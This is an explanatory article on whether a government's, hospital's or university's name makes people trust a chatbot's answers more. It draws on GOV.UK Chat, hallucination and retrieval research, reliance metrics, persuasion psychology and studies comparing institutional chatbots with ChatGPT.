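# How a government's or hospital's name affects trust in its chatbot

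## What does a chatbot gain from a government's or hospital's name?

Governments, hospitals and universities increasingly offer the public chatbots under their own names. They usually buy access to the underlying language model from a company such as Anthropic or Google, which sells the same model to many other customers. For example, someone who wants to know what it costs to register a company in Britain can ask Claude, Anthropic's model, on Anthropic's website, or ask GOV.UK Chat, which also runs on Claude, in the British government's app. In the app, the reply appears under the emblem of the state that sets the fee. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, notes that people may trust a law firm's chatbot more than Microsoft's, even though both may run on the same model.

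Borrowed authority is the extra trust people place in a chatbot's answers because of the institution's name, whether or not the answers are accurate. It may be harmless, depending on how often the answers are wrong and which ones people act on.

### Who offers these chatbots, and who does what

GOV.UK Chat has been open to all users of the UK government's app since May 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). Singapore was testing a public chatbot by August (CNA, 2026, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*), and the US government launched America.gov in September with Google as its technology partner (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). Before Iceland's 2026 referendum on accession talks with the European Union, the University of Iceland prepared a service to answer questions about the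 EU, built on Google's Gemini models. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*) evaluated the service before launch. They also mention New York City's earlier chatbot for businesses, which told firms to break the law.

Hospitals have since started offering chatbots too. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut is piloting PatientGPT, and Sutter Health in California and Reid Health in Indiana use Emmie, a chatbot from the medical-records company Epic. The American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT*, which describes both chatbots, also cites a March 2026 poll in which about 32% of US adults reported asking chatbots about their health. So for many patients, the alternative to the hospital's chatbot may be a commercial one rather than a nurse.

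In October 2025, DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, published a record of who does what on GOV.UK Chat. Anthropic, the developer, supplies the model and some engineering advice. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, chooses which pages the system may use, writes the model's instructions, runs checks on the answers, and reminds users to verify them against the linked pages. It does not train the model. The user asks the question and decides what to do with the reply. Hospitals often have another company between them and the model, as Hartford does with K Health.

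Judging how much of the extra trust a chatbot deserves means separating the official name from the pages and checks behind its answers. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the chatbot scores above widely used consumer assistants on government questions. If so, a user has some reason to prefer the official version. But that reason comes from the pages and checks, and it would be just as good if the service had no emblem.

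### How a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model is a program that estimates which text is likely to follow other text. Its developer adjusts the numbers inside the program until its estimates fit the patterns in a very large body of writing. To answer a question, the program picks a likely next word or word fragment, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It doesn't look anything up unless someone has added a search tool.

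Language models almost always get grammar and spelling right because these follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, but many facts follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Kalai's birthday. They asked a leading open model for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also calculated a minimum rate for such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

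Fees, deadlines and income thresholds are similarly arbitrary, and they also change. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) quotes an example from officials at Britain's Department for Business and Trade. Google's AI overview, the summary above its search results, gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, the fee to incorporate a company has been £124 by post and £100 online. The wrong answer was in plain English and exact to the pound, so a reader who did not already know the fee could not tell from the wording that it was wrong.

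Later training teaches the model to admit ignorance to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the standard tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error, which makes a guess worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, an error loses nine points and the model does best to answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, which seems closer to how one would want a benefits office to behave. Human raters add to the problem because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent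 answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) defines a hallucination as a response that presents incorrect information as fact. Newer models hallucinate less often. Institutions can reduce hallucination further with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and the model then writes an answer from them.

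Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a typical version. Engineers first filter the website's pages and split them into passages. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it too and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest, giving extra weight to current and authoritative pages. The model then receives the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer only from the passages. For the company fee, those passages come from the current fee page. A separate check screens the answer before the user sees it.

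Answering from retrieved passages removes many errors, but several kinds remain. According to *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), the model may ignore the passages and rely on its training text, misread them, add up their figures wrongly, leave out a critical detail, or answer when it should decline. In one example, the model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The search returned text about 2018 that didn't mention fundraising, but the model answered anyway. Incomplete answers are a particular concern in public services because readers are unlikely to notice a missing condition. The Government Digital Service says that many of its chatbot's inaccuracies are of this kind.

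*SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, cites legal research tools that hallucinated in up to 33% of cases despite their vendors' assurances. Those tools used older models, so the figure is a poor guide to current rates. Some causes of hallucination depend less on the model's generation, such as retrieved passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer, or documents that contradict each other.

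What the system retrieves also matters. In the Icelandic evaluation, five experts reviewed answers from two versions of the service, one searching the open web and one limited to the university's own archive. They flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 reviewed web answers (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the archive's articles far less often, and only for being out of date, since the archive stopped in 2013. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that retrieval "moves the problem rather than removing it". They also found that an answer's fluency and fit to the question did not indicate whether its sources were sound.

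### Trust in the institution, perceived reliability and reliance

Public trust in an official chatbot can mean at least three things. Institutional trust is confidence in the government, hospital or university itself. Perceived reliability is a user's estimate of how often the chatbot's answers are right. Reliance is acting on a particular answer.

Surveys can easily measure trust in an institution separately from views of a chatbot. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a study of DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China, asks respondents how much they trust the central government and, in a separate item, whether they trusted ChatGPT's professionalism and reliability before using it. Neither item measures whether respondents acted on a chatbot's answers.

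People's reliance on a chatbot can differ from their trust in it or in the institution behind it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and note that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A patient may trust a hospital completely but not take its chatbot seriously. Someone who thinks poorly of the government may follow GOV.UK Chat's answer about a tax deadline because the telephone line has closed for the day. So when a survey finds that an official name raises trust, it is still unclear whether the name also leads people to follow more wrong answers.

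### Measuring reliance

To answer that question, researchers need to show people right and wrong answers and record which ones they follow. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, did this with 61 community health workers in rural India. They presented the same health content under four chatbot identities, one of them bearing the health department's emblem, made half of the answers wrong, and asked after each whether the worker would follow the advice. Their two central measures are simple:

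Overreliance = Pr(follow | the answer is wrong)

Calibrated trust = Pr(follow | the answer is right) − Pr(follow | the answer is wrong)

Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that users follow. Calibrated trust is the gap between how often they follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones, so it measures whether they can tell the two apart. (A yes or no about a mock-up conversation is still a stated intention, though it comes closer to action than a rating of trust on a five-point scale.)

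Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. The table compares four invented users.

| User | Right answers followed (of 90) | Wrong answers followed (of 10) | Overreliance | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical: follows 95% of right, 90% of wrong | 85.5 | 9 | 90% | 5 points |
| Selective: follows 95% of right, 45% of wrong | 85.5 | 4.5 | 45% | 50 points |
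| Wary: follows 60% of right, 30% of wrong | 54 | 3 | 30% | 30 points |
| Follows everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 0 points |

The uncritical and the selective user get the same benefit from the chatbot. The only difference is that the uncritical user acts on 9 errors, while the selective user acts on an average of 4.5.

Now suppose the wary user is someone reading an unbranded chatbot, and an official emblem makes this person more trusting. If the emblem raises the share of right answers followed from 60% to 95% and leaves the wrong ones at 30%, the user gains 31.5 correct answers at no cost. Borrowed authority has done nothing but good. If the emblem turns the wary user into the uncritical one, the same 31.5 correct answers come with six additional errors. More generally, let p be the chatbot's accuracy, b the benefit of acting on a right answer and h the harm of acting on a wrong one, and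 count not acting as zero. If the name raises the share of right answers followed by Δr and of wrong answers by Δw, then

net effect per answer = p·b·Δr − (1 − p)·h·Δw

With the figures above, the emblem makes the user worse off once h is more than 5.25 times b. h is probably below that threshold for a question about a library's opening hours, but it could easily be a hundred times b for a question about the dose of a medicine. The extra trust does harm only through the second term, by making people accept wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected.

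A person who follows all of a chatbot's answers and a person who follows none both score zero on calibrated trust, though the first gets 90 correct answers and the second gets none. The score also doesn't depend on the chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot improves to 99 right answers in 100, the uncritical user acts on 0.9 errors instead of 9 but still scores 5 points. It is therefore worth reporting both follow rates along with the gap.

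An accurate estimate of the chatbot's reliability doesn't guarantee a good score either. A user who correctly believes that 90% of the answers are right might follow a random 90% of them. That user would act on about 9 of every 10 wrong answers and have a calibrated trust of zero. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites an older standard from research on industrial automation, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, confidence that comes from an emblem is uncalibrated even if it roughly matches the chatbot's reliability.

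*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which leaves out agreement that would have happened anyway by counting only the cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. If the uncritical user already held the mistaken view in four of the ten wrong cases, the chatbot changed their mind in five of the remaining six. This is arguably the better test of borrowed authority, but it requires asking people for their own answer first, which few users of a public service would have occasion to give.

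Users seem to learn from experience when to trust a chatbot only if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used reasoning questions hard enough that people in a preliminary study got only 47% right. Participants discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance also tended to start high and to fall only with evidence of error. The assistants carried no institution's name, and the questions had little in common with a benefits claim, but claimants can lack feedback too. A claimant who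 loses money because a chatbot left out a condition may never find out, and will have no reason to trust the next answer any less.

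## Why might an institution's name make an answer seem more reliable?

Psychologists studied how a source's name affects belief long before chatbots existed. They usually give different people the same text under different names, so that any difference in reactions comes from the name.

### The same text under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students four short articles on controversies of the time, such as whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription and whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. Under the submarine article, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, while others saw *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, which 1%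 considered trustworthy. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either source could plausibly have written either version.

The students gave their opinions five days before reading, straight afterwards and four weeks later. Sixty-one of them attended all three sessions, which yielded 244 readings. The name affected whether they accepted an article's conclusion. Straight after reading, the net share of opinions that had moved towards the article's position was 23.0% under the trusted names and 6.6% under the distrusted ones. The name had no visible effect on how much they learned, as they answered 84% of the quiz questions correctly under the trusted names and 82% under the distrusted ones.

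This gap of 16 points probably overstates the effect a hospital's logo could have. Nearly all the students distrusted *Pravda*, and few people today distrust ChatGPT that much. Hovland and Weiss also had no group that read the articles without a named source, and they attribute the gap mainly to students rejecting the distrusted sources. If they are right, an official name may work less by impressing people than by removing their suspicion of a chatbot. The gap also varied by topic, from 36 points for submarines to a slight advantage for the distrusted source in an article on the future of cinemas.

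Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Net agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points to about 12%, and net agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4 points to about 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with its source, so they had stopped discounting what they had read under *Pravda*'s name. A chatbot's user usually sees the institution's name while reading, so the name should have the most influence on someone who acts at once. A patient who recalls the advice a month later may give it no more weight than advice from an unbranded chatbot.

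### When people judge by the source

People rely on an institution's name only some of the time. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. People can take the central route, thinking through the arguments, or the peripheral route, relying on a simple cue such as an expert's name. Which route they take depends on whether they are motivated and able to think about the message.

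In an earlier experiment, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the part about motivation. The researchers played 145 University of Missouri students a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. Some heard strong arguments, with statistics, and others heard weak ones, such as the success of a friend who had taken such an exam. The researchers said the recording came from either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. They told half the students that the exam might start the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might start in ten years. The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher is more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

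| Exam might start | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students the exam would affect, strong arguments raised the average by about 1.1 and the expert source raised it by only 0.1. Among the other students, the expert source raised it by about 0.7 and strong arguments by 0.3.

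I think people who ask about their own benefits or medicines still pay attention to the institution's emblem, even though the answer matters to them.

Unlike the students, a user who is told that registering a company costs £40 has no arguments to weigh, and can't work out by careful thought that the true fee is £124. Petty and Cacioppo note that people who are eager to judge a message correctly but lack the ability may have to rely on the credibility of its source. Motivated users may therefore depend on the institution's name as much as indifferent ones do, unless they can check the answer elsewhere.

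The model also predicts that attitudes formed through the peripheral route fade sooner and are less likely to guide behaviour. People who rate an official chatbot as more trustworthy may therefore not rely on it more, though this doubt is weaker when they act within minutes of reading the answer.

### Authority cues and trust transfer

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) applies similar ideas to websites and other digital media. A feature of the interface acts as a cue that brings to mind a rule of thumb, which people then use to judge the content. Under one such rule, the authority heuristic, people believe content more readily when it appears to come from an expert or official body. Sundar's conditions for using such a rule are easily met in a hospital's app, because the patient can see the hospital's name, has often relied on the rule that medical experts are right, and is asking a medical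 question. People often apply these rules without noticing and say only that the message felt credible, so asking users why they trusted an answer may not reveal the influence of the hospital's name.

Sundar also points out that online information often passes through several parties, which makes its source hard to identify. Likewise, an official chatbot's answer is written by a developer's model, using passages that software selected from pages officials wrote. A user who sees the institution's emblem can simply take the institution to be the source.

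The chatbot may also benefit from being a machine. In an experiment that Sundar describes, people rated identical news stories as better when they believed a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. Sundar attributes this to people expecting machines to be free of ideological bias. An official chatbot could combine this apparent neutrality with the institution's authority, although selecting news stories is very different from answering a tax question.

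Trust can also pass from a known party to an unknown one. In *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, Stewart (2003) argues that a link from a trusted website can make shoppers trust an unfamiliar company, depending on how similar and closely connected the two organisations seem. An official chatbot creates a closer association than a link does, because the institution and the developer's model appear to the user as a single party.

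*Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya* (Chen, Kombo and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reasons why trust might transfer from a trusted party to a newcomer. The trusted party may know more about the newcomer than the public does, so its willingness to be involved is informative. It may also suffer if the newcomer lets people down. Both reasons apply to a hospital that puts its name on a chatbot, if the hospital has looked into the product and would suffer when the chatbot makes mistakes.

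### From a logo to a belief about accuracy

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which describes how people judge a system's quality from what they can see of it. The model starts with the system's actual properties, such as its error rate, its training data and the company behind it. It defines actual trustworthiness as how well these properties fit the user's own standards. A system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for a specialist.

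Users can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as published test results, the look of the interface, a colleague's recommendation or a logo. A cue helps only if it is relevant, meaning that it varies with the system's real quality, and available to the user. The user then has to detect it and give it the right weight (utilisation). The result is perceived trustworthiness, which can be wrong if any of these steps fails.

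A patient who opens a hospital's chatbot for the first time may rely mostly on the logo at the top of the screen to judge its reliability, because there is little else to go on. The share of test questions the chatbot answered correctly would be a highly relevant cue, but the hospital may not have published it, or may have put it behind a link that the patient never opens. Schlicker and colleagues give the assumption that a popular company's logo indicates high accuracy as an example of poor cue utilisation.

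A logo can be unrelated to a chatbot's accuracy. If a hospital and a software company offer the same model with the same instructions and documents, their chatbots will make errors at the same rate. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) examine a German university's chatbot that differed from a commercial one mainly in its interface. They argue that users may take the university's logo as a sign of approval and become less alert to hallucinations.

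Research on automation distinguishes a system's purpose, roughly whose interests it serves, from its performance. A university's logo is some evidence of its chatbot's purpose, because a university has less reason than a company to sell its students something. It is a mistake to extend that confidence to performance, since a chatbot built without a commercial motive can still invent a reference.

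*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) suggests testing a cue by changing the quality it is supposed to reflect and seeing whether people's trust changes too. A logo fails this test if it stays in place after a model update has made the answers worse. But the paper also accepts that cues from outside the model, including organisational processes, can help people judge it. On this view, whether a hospital's logo is a good cue depends on what the hospital did before adding it.

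### When the name is good evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that good chatbots are right 95% of the time and poor ones 75%. If half of all unvetted chatbots are good, a patient who picks one at random should expect 85% accuracy. If 80% of hospital-approved chatbots are good, the expected accuracy of an approved one is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%

The hospital's name is then worth 6 points, and a patient who trusts the chatbot more because of it is reasoning correctly. In general,

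value of the name = (share of approved chatbots that are good − share of unvetted chatbots that are good) × (accuracy of good ones − accuracy of poor ones)

A hospital that accepts whatever its supplier offers does no screening, so its name is no evidence that its chatbot is good. If half the chatbots on offer are good, a hospital has to approve good ones at four times the rate of poor ones for 80% of those it approves to be good.

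This doesn't have to take much testing. If the hospital asks each chatbot 20 questions and approves those that get at least 18 right, it will approve about 92% of the good ones and 9% of the poor ones, which is better than the example requires. But the questions have to resemble the ones patients ask, and someone has to know the right answers. Real chatbots may also differ by much less than 20 points, and the test would then need many more questions.

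The value of the name also depends on what the patient would use instead. Someone with good reason to think a commercial assistant is 95% accurate shouldn't switch to a hospital chatbot they expect to be 91% accurate.

Even when the name is good evidence of accuracy, people can easily overestimate how strong that evidence is. If p is again the chatbot's accuracy, b the benefit of acting on a right answer and h the harm of acting on a wrong one, acting without checking is worthwhile when h/b is less than p/(1 − p). At 85% accuracy, the harm can be up to 5.7 times the benefit. At 91%, it can be up to 10.1 times, so a patient who sees the hospital's name can reasonably act on somewhat riskier answers. But a patient who takes the name to mean 99% accuracy, an overestimate of 8 points, will accept a harm of up to 99 times the benefit, almost ten times the limit at 91%.

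The name is also the same on every answer, so the patient can't use it to pick out the 9 in 100 that are wrong. Schlicker and colleagues note that users have to judge both whether a system is trustworthy in general and whether a particular output is wrong.

### What the institution has checked

The usual mistake in trusting a chatbot because of an institution's name is to assume that the institution has checked its answers. A government department is responsible for the text of its fee page and can correct it, so readers have good reason to trust that page. They may extend the same trust to the department's chatbot. Some users of GOV.UK Chat did this, believing that GOV.UK content could not be wrong. But the chatbot writes a new answer each time, and no official reads it before the user does.

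Suppose that 99% of the relevant pages are correct and that the model conveys them faithfully 92% of the time (again, invented numbers). About 91% of the answers will be both faithful and correct. A user who judges the chatbot by the pages will expect one error in 100 answers, when there are about nine. Similarly, a hospital's clinicians may have approved one leaflet on a painkiller and another on kidney disease, but if a patient asks about both, the chatbot may combine them into advice that no clinician has seen. By testing a large sample of answers, the hospital could estimate how often such answers are wrong, but not whether this patient's answer is wrong.

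The institution may also have approved the chatbot for reasons other than accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues describe how people rely on others' assessments of a system, which they call trust by proxy, and are misled when those others have different standards. An organisation may consider a system trustworthy because it is likely to cut costs. A hospital might choose a chatbot because it keeps records secure and reduces calls to the switchboard, and patients could reasonably but wrongly assume that the hospital had chosen the most accurate one.

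### When the name lowers trust

These explanations assume that people trust the institution, and many don't. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which more people trusted business than government in 24 of 28 countries. In their own experiment, they told Kenyans that a new online portal for county services came from the telecoms company Safaricom, from the county government or from both. People were more willing to use the portal when they heard that Safaricom was delivering it, and the effect was concentrated among those who already distrusted the government. The partnership with Safaricom did not raise trust in the government overall. The portal was not a chatbot, but the result suggests that a government's name discourages some people from using a service.

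A government's name can also deter people who fear officials from using its chatbot, even if they consider the government competent and expect reliable answers. Someone who suspects they have been receiving too much housing benefit may expect the official chatbot to answer accurately but still prefer to ask a commercial one, for fear that the benefits office will see the question.

Some people also object to the chatbot because it is a machine. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm does the job equally well, though some researchers use the term only for the loss of trust after people see an algorithm make a mistake. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 318 Chinese citizens considered government services delivered by either a chatbot or a human official. They saw more risk in the chatbot's service and were less willing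 to use it, though high trust in the government reduced this reluctance. Because the experiment compared the chatbot with human officials, it doesn't show whether people would prefer a commercial chatbot to the government's.

The evidence on algorithm aversion is mixed. Some studies have instead found algorithm appreciation, where people prefer advice from a machine, and automation bias can also lead people to rely too heavily on machines. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* cites research suggesting that people who think their government is corrupt may prefer AI to its officials. It also cites evidence that people generalise more from one AI system's failure to other AI systems than from one person's failure to other people. If so, a widely reported error by one city's chatbot could reduce trust in another government's chatbot, regardless of that chatbot's own record.

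Distrust and fear also affect who uses an official chatbot. People who want nothing to do with the government may never open its app, so those who do are probably more willing than most to believe what they read there. A survey of the whole population could therefore find that the official name makes little difference on average, even if it matters a lot to the people who use the chatbot.

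## Do people trust a chatbot more when an institution runs it?

An ideal test of how an institution's name affects trust would randomly assign people to see the same chatbot under different names. The experiment with Indian health workers came close. Other researchers have compared chatbots that differ in more than their names, or have varied something related to the name, such as a job title or the company behind a website. Their results conflict. People who use both a university's chatbot and ChatGPT say they trust the university's more, but when separate groups each rate one source, the institution's advantage is small, absent or reversed.

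### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

In the study closest to ordinary use, Hannig and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a large German university between March and May 2025. The university had launched its own chatbot at the end of 2024, and about 5,000 people were using it. By default it ran on GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time. The university hadn't trained the model further, and its standing instructions were a single sentence calling the model a helpful assistant. Most of the university's changes were visible to users, such as its name and colours and a display of how much of their monthly allowance was left.

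Of the 526 participants, 116 used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT at least once a month, 70 used only the university's, 217 used only ChatGPT and 123 used neither. Those 116 answered the same questions about each chatbot, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Average rating by people who used both | University's chatbot | ChatGPT | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
| Perceived hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 |
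| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 |

The effect size d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. By the usual benchmarks, the difference in privacy concerns is large (above 0.8), and the differences in trust and perceived hallucinations are just below that threshold. The differences in caution and usefulness are small enough that they could be due to chance.

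The trust score averages four ratings: trust in general, the system's good intentions, its integrity and its ability. A gap of 0.52 could arise almost entirely from people rating the university's chatbot one point higher on each of intentions and integrity, and the same on ability. The four ratings were also less consistent with each other for the university's chatbot than for ChatGPT (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.59 against 0.71). This could be because people trusted the university's motives more than its chatbot's skill, but other patterns could also produce it.

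Some of the extra trust had a sound basis. The university kept data processing within the EU, excluded chats from model training and made the chatbot available only on its internal network. Users' trust in the chatbot also correlated more strongly with their privacy concerns (−0.48) than with the hallucinations they had noticed (−0.36). These protections are a sound reason to trust the chatbot with an unpublished manuscript, even if it is no better than ChatGPT at finding references.

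The ratings of hallucinations are closer to a measure of perceived reliability. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I have noticed the chatbot making up facts." They agreed less about the university's chatbot, yet reported being just as careful with it. Three questions about caution asked whether they checked important information elsewhere, adjusted their prompts to get more reliable answers, and considered how much accuracy mattered before using a chatbot. The answers were only loosely related (alpha was 0.40), so their average is a poor measure of caution. People may also say they check more often than they do.

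Another explanation, from Hannig and colleagues, is that the university's design weakens people's intuitive sense that something is wrong but doesn't change deliberate habits such as looking up a reference. A researcher might still check every citation before submitting a paper but be less likely to stop at an odd claim in a summary.

### Did the university's chatbot make fewer mistakes?

If the university's chatbot did hallucinate less, its users were simply right. To check, Hannig and colleagues put 50 questions to both chatbots from TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that invite common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. This looks worse for the university, but 50 questions are too few to tell:

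z = (0.50 − 0.38) / √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 1.2

Two chatbots with the same true error rate would show a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. A test would need roughly 260 questions per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

In a second test, both chatbots judged whether 10,000 prepared answers contained hallucinations. The university's chatbot was right 71.9% of the time and ChatGPT 70.1%. Spotting errors in existing text is a different task from avoiding them when generating text, so this test doesn't show which chatbot makes fewer errors in its own answers either.

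Hannig and colleagues conclude that users may be underestimating the risk of errors from the university's chatbot. A more cautious reading is that users noticed fewer errors, but the tests provided no evidence that the chatbot made fewer. Neither test used the questions that students and staff asked, and the fact that half of TruthfulQA's answers are false is weak evidence of how often a chatbot errs when someone asks it to tidy up an email.

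### How much of the gap comes from the logo?

The two chatbots differed in several ways besides the university's name. ChatGPT displayed a reminder under the text box that it can make mistakes, while the university warned users only on the login page. Only ChatGPT could search the web and read uploaded files. The university had also set its chatbot's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Any of these differences could affect how many errors people notice.

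People also used the two chatbots for different things. Those who used both kept the university's chatbot almost entirely for work or study, but split their use of ChatGPT between work and private life. About 67% searched for information with ChatGPT and 53% with the university's chatbot. A chatbot has fewer chances to invent a fact when someone mostly asks it to improve a paragraph. The survey asked participants to think only of their work or study, but they may have found it hard to remember which of ChatGPT's mistakes occurred there and which in private use.

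Another possibility is that people remembered older versions of ChatGPT. It had been public since late 2022, at first with a weaker model, and many participants may have caught it inventing references long before the university's chatbot existed. The statement about having noticed made-up facts had no time limit, so the university's chatbot may have benefited from being new.

Hannig and colleagues ruled out some explanations. The university let users switch to other models, and 41% of those who used both chatbots had done so, but the differences in trust and perceived hallucinations were about the same among the 68 who had never switched. The gap in perceived hallucinations also remained after allowing for how often people used each chatbot. Nor did the extra trust depend much on how well people understood the system, as measured by a short quiz. (One false statement in the quiz was that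 the university had trained the models itself.)

People who used only one of the chatbots trusted them about equally, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that the logo raises trust. Trust averaged 3.33 among those who used only the university's chatbot and 3.27 among those who used only ChatGPT. The uncertainty interval for this difference of 0.06 runs from about −0.15 to 0.27, which excludes the gap of 0.52 found among people who used both. Perceived hallucinations still differed, at 3.40 for the university's chatbot and 3.75 for ChatGPT, but by less than among people who used both.

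Self-selection could explain the missing difference in trust. People who distrust ChatGPT tend not to use it, so those who use only ChatGPT are a fairly trusting group. It is also possible that the larger gap arises only when people compare the two chatbots. People who used both rated the university's chatbot higher, and ChatGPT lower, than each chatbot's exclusive users did. They answered questions about the university's chatbot first and ChatGPT second, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. If comparison creates the gap, a patient who has used only a hospital's chatbot may not trust it more because a hospital runs it.

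If trust in the university carried over to its chatbot, the gap should also be larger among people who trusted the university more. The gap grew by only 0.07 points for each extra point of trust in the university, with an uncertainty range from −0.10 to 0.23. Hannig and colleagues therefore found no support for this prediction, but the range is wide. At its upper end, the gap would differ by almost half a point between two people whose trust in the university differed by two points, which is nearly as large as the average gap. The researchers had planned for 250 participants who used both chatbots but got fewer than half that number.

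An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign people to eight versions of one chatbot, covering every combination of with or without the university's logo, a warning under the text box and a privacy promise. Half the participants would see the logo, so a total of about 800 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the logo as small as 0.2 standard deviations. The same 800 people would give the same chance of detecting an effect of that size for the warning or the privacy promise.

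### A medical label without a hospital

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports an experiment whose main strength is random assignment. In July 2025, 1,502 US adults read conversations in which a fictional patient asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze their eggs. Some read that the advice came from a registered nurse answering through an online patient portal. Others read that it came from an "AI nurse", described as a custom system trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use. The researchers registered their main predictions beforehand.

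| Average rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should take the advice (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

(The first two rows cover the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations.)

The specialist label did not raise the AI nurse's ratings above ChatGPT's on any of these measures. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a tiny benefit. Based on the published standard errors, the label's effect on credibility was between a loss of about 0.2 points and a gain of about 0.05.

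Landrum and colleagues suggest that people may already consider ChatGPT competent in medicine, or may trust it because they know it, whereas nobody had heard of the AI nurse. They also point out that each participant saw only one source and so could not compare it with another. The German survey fits this last explanation, since the university's chatbot had no advantage in trust among people who used only one system.

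The result applies only indirectly to a hospital's name. Participants heard that the AI nurse was trained on medical data, but not that any hospital had tested it or would take responsibility for its mistakes. The human nurse, by contrast, had a licence and appeared in a patient portal. A hospital that put its name on the AI nurse would add a reputation that the label alone lacked. The experiment does show that people don't automatically believe a chatbot more because it has a medical title.

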